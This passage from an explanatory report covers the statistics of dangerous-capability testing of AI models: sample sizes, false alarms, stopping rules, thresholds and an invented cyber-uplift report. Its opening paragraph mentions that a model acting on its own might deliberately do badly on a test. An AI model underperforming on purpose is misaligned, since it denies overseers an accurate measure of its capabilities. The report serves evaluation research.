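Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that their argument is weaker for misuse by people, because a tester then has to find only what attackers could find. Testers may have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters. Barnett and Thiergart see no similar weakness in their argument when a model acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester had discovered or deliberately do badly on the test.

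A tester can still support a limited claim, for example that a stated kind of attacker with a stated budget has less than a 10% chance of success using the best setup found. Claims about what the model could never do need evidence other than failed attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that even a lower bound may not hold outside the test setting.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A threshold based on test results can fail in two ways. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that missing a critical capability can lead to risky decisions, while a test that is too strict needlessly restricts a useful model and may lose credibility when a real danger appears. The table compares four rules for a developer who wants to act if a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task but not if it succeeds in 1%.

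| Runs | Successes that trigger action | False alarm if p = 1% | Missed danger if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | At least 2 | 2% | 39% |
| 100 | At least 4 | 2% | under 1% |
| 20, then 80 more after any success | At least 3 of the 80 | under 1% | 13% |

With only 20 runs, the developer can reduce false alarms only by missing more dangerous models. The last rule uses fresh runs to check early successes, and it requires an average of 35 runs for a model with p = 1%. The rule misses 12% of dangerous models in the first stage, so a developer worried mainly about missing them should do all 100 runs.

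The choice between the first two rules depends on how common dangerous models are and how harmful each kind of error is. If one model in 20 is dangerous, acting on a single success is better only if missing a dangerous model is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, studied missed dangers across a whole set of tests. Their model puts danger on a single scale and gives the tests a detection rate r at each level. If a model's true level y is above the threshold y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

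exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to y

Suppose the threshold is level 5 and the model reaches level 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 throughout, the chance of a miss is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%. These figures match the rounded results of Bova and colleagues, who also found that the chance of a miss exceeds 80% if the threshold lies above the level where tests become sparse.

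They conclude that testers should divide their effort between tests near the current estimated level of danger and much harder ones. Testers who look only around a distant threshold may not notice that models are approaching it, while estimates based only on tests near the current level fall further behind as models improve.

The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so it can show the benefit of more tests but not the drawback. Its estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If 20 tests above the AI model's true level each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the estimate would be too high 18% of the time. Adding harder tests therefore makes it more important to confirm each alarm.

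Bova and colleagues also warn that a developer facing a deadline may dismiss real alarms as false. Choosing the confirmation rule before the test makes this harder.

### When to stop testing

A tester who decides when to stop based on the results can bias the reported success rate. Suppose the tester runs a task until the first success, on attempt n, and reports a success rate of 1/n. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rates average 16%, because a lucky early success gives a very high figure. Stopping at the third success, on attempt n, and reporting 2/(n − 1) removes the bias.

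Early stopping can also weaken a claim of safety. After 285 attempts with no success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that pass@10 is below 10%. With one success, the same claim takes 451 attempts. A tester might plan for 285 attempts but, after seeing one success, continue to 451 in the hope of seeing no more. A model with a pass@10 of exactly 10% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. A tester who plans both stages in advance can correct for this with slightly longer runs.

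Stopping after a few failures is riskier still. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a feature of Inspect, the institute's testing software, that can skip a task's remaining repeats once a model has failed it consistently. This saves money when the tester wants an average score, but after five straight failures, p could still be as high as 45%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a more careful tool that is also from AISI. It uses a Bayesian model to calculate an interval for the average success rate and stops when the interval is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide at 97% credibility. It can also stop when more data is barely narrowing the interval. These rules apply to repeats of each task and to the whole set of tasks.

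Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned runs. The tool recorded where it would have stopped while the full test continued, so the comparison used the same model outputs. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The early scores differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

These results support using optstop for average scores but are weaker evidence for tests of rare dangerous successes. For success rates below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five as a safeguard before checking whether to stop. The main experiment never triggered this safeguard because its lowest success rate was about 5%, though Pilditch tested it separately.

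A simplified calculation shows why the safeguard matters. With a single task and a uniform prior, 68 straight failures narrow the 97% interval to less than 5 points, but p could still be almost 5%, which would make pass@10 about 40%. Narrowing the interval to less than 1 point takes about 350 straight failures and lowers the upper bound on pass@10 to below 10%.

A Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and the data but not on why the tester stopped, and Pilditch gives this as a reason for the approach. This doesn't guarantee that a 94% interval contains the true value 94% of the time. In simulations with moderately varied tasks, the model's intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. Optstop also can't add runs beyond the planned budget, and it requires tasks in random order. If it cuts attempts per task below k, the tester has to extrapolate to estimate pass@k.

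AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying Optstop first on finished tests, then alongside a full run, and only then letting it stop a live run. Optstop records the reason for each decision to stop, so others can check it.

For deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, Abraham Wald's sequential test is better suited than an interval of fixed width. After every attempt, the tester compares the probability of the results so far under the dangerous and safe success rates, and stops when the ratio reaches a limit set in advance. To distinguish a success rate p of 10% from 1% with a 5% error rate in each direction, the tester can stop after 31 straight failures or after two successes in the first 19 attempts. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 61 attempts. After 31 straight failures, 1% fits the results better than 10% does, but p could still be 4%.

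### Testing several tasks at once

Suppose a developer will act if a model exceeds a limit on any of 20 tasks, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a safe model will trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer has to reduce the chance for each test to about 0.25%.

A developer who promises to release a model only after ruling out danger on all 20 tasks doesn't need this correction. If one task is over the limit, the model can pass only if that task's test wrongly rules out danger, which happens at most 5% of the time. For a limit of 10% on pass@10, 285 straight failures per task are still enough. But safe models would nearly always be blocked from release. If every task had a pass@10 of 1%, the chance of no success on any of them would be 0.3%.

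A developer who wants to say which individual tasks are safe, with 95% confidence in the whole list, needs to apply the correction again. That requires 569 straight failures on each task. A developer who can't do that many runs could choose fewer tasks that better represent the danger.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

All these calculations assume that the tester chose k, the limit and the stopping rule before seeing the results. Gekker and colleagues say developers should agree on thresholds when they design a test rather than debate them during it. They also say a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and closely connected to a specific threat, and that experts should be able to agree whether a model has crossed it.

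One of their own examples is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's Critical level. The criterion is whether a model can write malicious code that moves through a network and goes undetected "with high probability" by standard security products, but they don't specify the probability, the number of attempts or the products.

Companies' published policies are often less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken mostly from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Some had also weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Numerical thresholds make such changes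 visible, though they don't prevent them.

Bova and colleagues suggest registering new tests in advance, along with the results expected if current estimates of danger are right and those expected if the estimates are too low. This would make a surprising result harder to explain away.

A threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. The EU Code allows lighter testing for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, and calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison. Variation between runs sets the minimum margin. If each model is run once in full and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as was typical for coding agents, the new model's true lead could be up to 3.5 points larger than the observed one at 95% confidence. Averaging nine runs of each model reduces this to 1.2 points. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty if the benchmark is meant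 to represent a wider class of tasks.

### A sample report

The table shows a report on an invented test. In it, a small criminal group has $1,000 to spend on finding and exploiting a flaw in a server program that it can run on its own computer. The developer of a new model wants to know whether the model could do this for the group, and how much better the new model is than the old one.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
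|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Can restart the program freely and see when an attack works | Rule from Wei and colleagues |
| Attempts allowed (k) | 50 | Arithmetic: $1,000 at $20 a run |
| Budget per run | $20 for either model | Equal-cost comparison |
| Setups tried | 12, with 20 runs each; the best succeeded in 3 of 20; all results published | AISI also reports negative results internally |
| Fresh runs of the best setup | New model 8 of 200; old model 2 of 200 | Advice from METR and the International Network to separate tuning from testing |
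| 95% interval for p | New 1.7% to 7.7%; old 0.1% to 3.6% | Exact binomial interval |
| Pass@1, pass@10, pass@50 | New 4%, 34%, 90%; old 1%, 10%, 44% | Standard estimator |
| 95% interval for pass@50 | New 58% to 98%; old 6% to 84% | Arithmetic |
| Uplift | Worth about 4 times as many attempts; 95% interval 0.8 to 39 times | Arithmetic |
| Grader error | People read all 10 accepted runs and found no false successes; they read 100 rejected runs and found no missed successes, so the share missed is probably below 3% | Human check of the grader |
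| Stopping rule | Exactly 200 fresh runs of each model | Arithmetic |
| Threshold, set before testing | Reached if the whole interval for pass@50 is above 50%; ruled out if it is all below 10%; otherwise undecided | Gekker and colleagues for setting it early; the numbers are invented |
| Result | Reached | Lower end of 58% |
| Chance against a live target | 29% if defenders detect 10% of attempts | Detection formula |

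The result excludes the best setup's 15% from the first round, because the winner of 12 noisy comparisons was probably lucky. The fresh runs gave 4%, which is still enough to cross the threshold for an attacker with 50 attempts.

The uplift is much less certain. The new model produced 8 of the 10 successes, and the exact interval for its share is 44% to 97%, which gives an uplift range of 0.8 to 39 times. The old model may also be above the threshold. The tester chose the setup for the new model, so the comparison may favour that model. A fairer test would use the same budget to search for the best setup for each model.

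With this plan, the developer could have shown that the model was dangerous but not that it was safe. Even if all 200 fresh runs of the new model had failed, the upper end of the interval for its pass@50 would have been 60%. Getting it below 10% would have taken 1,751 straight failures and about $35,000, and the result would still have applied only to this program and this setup.
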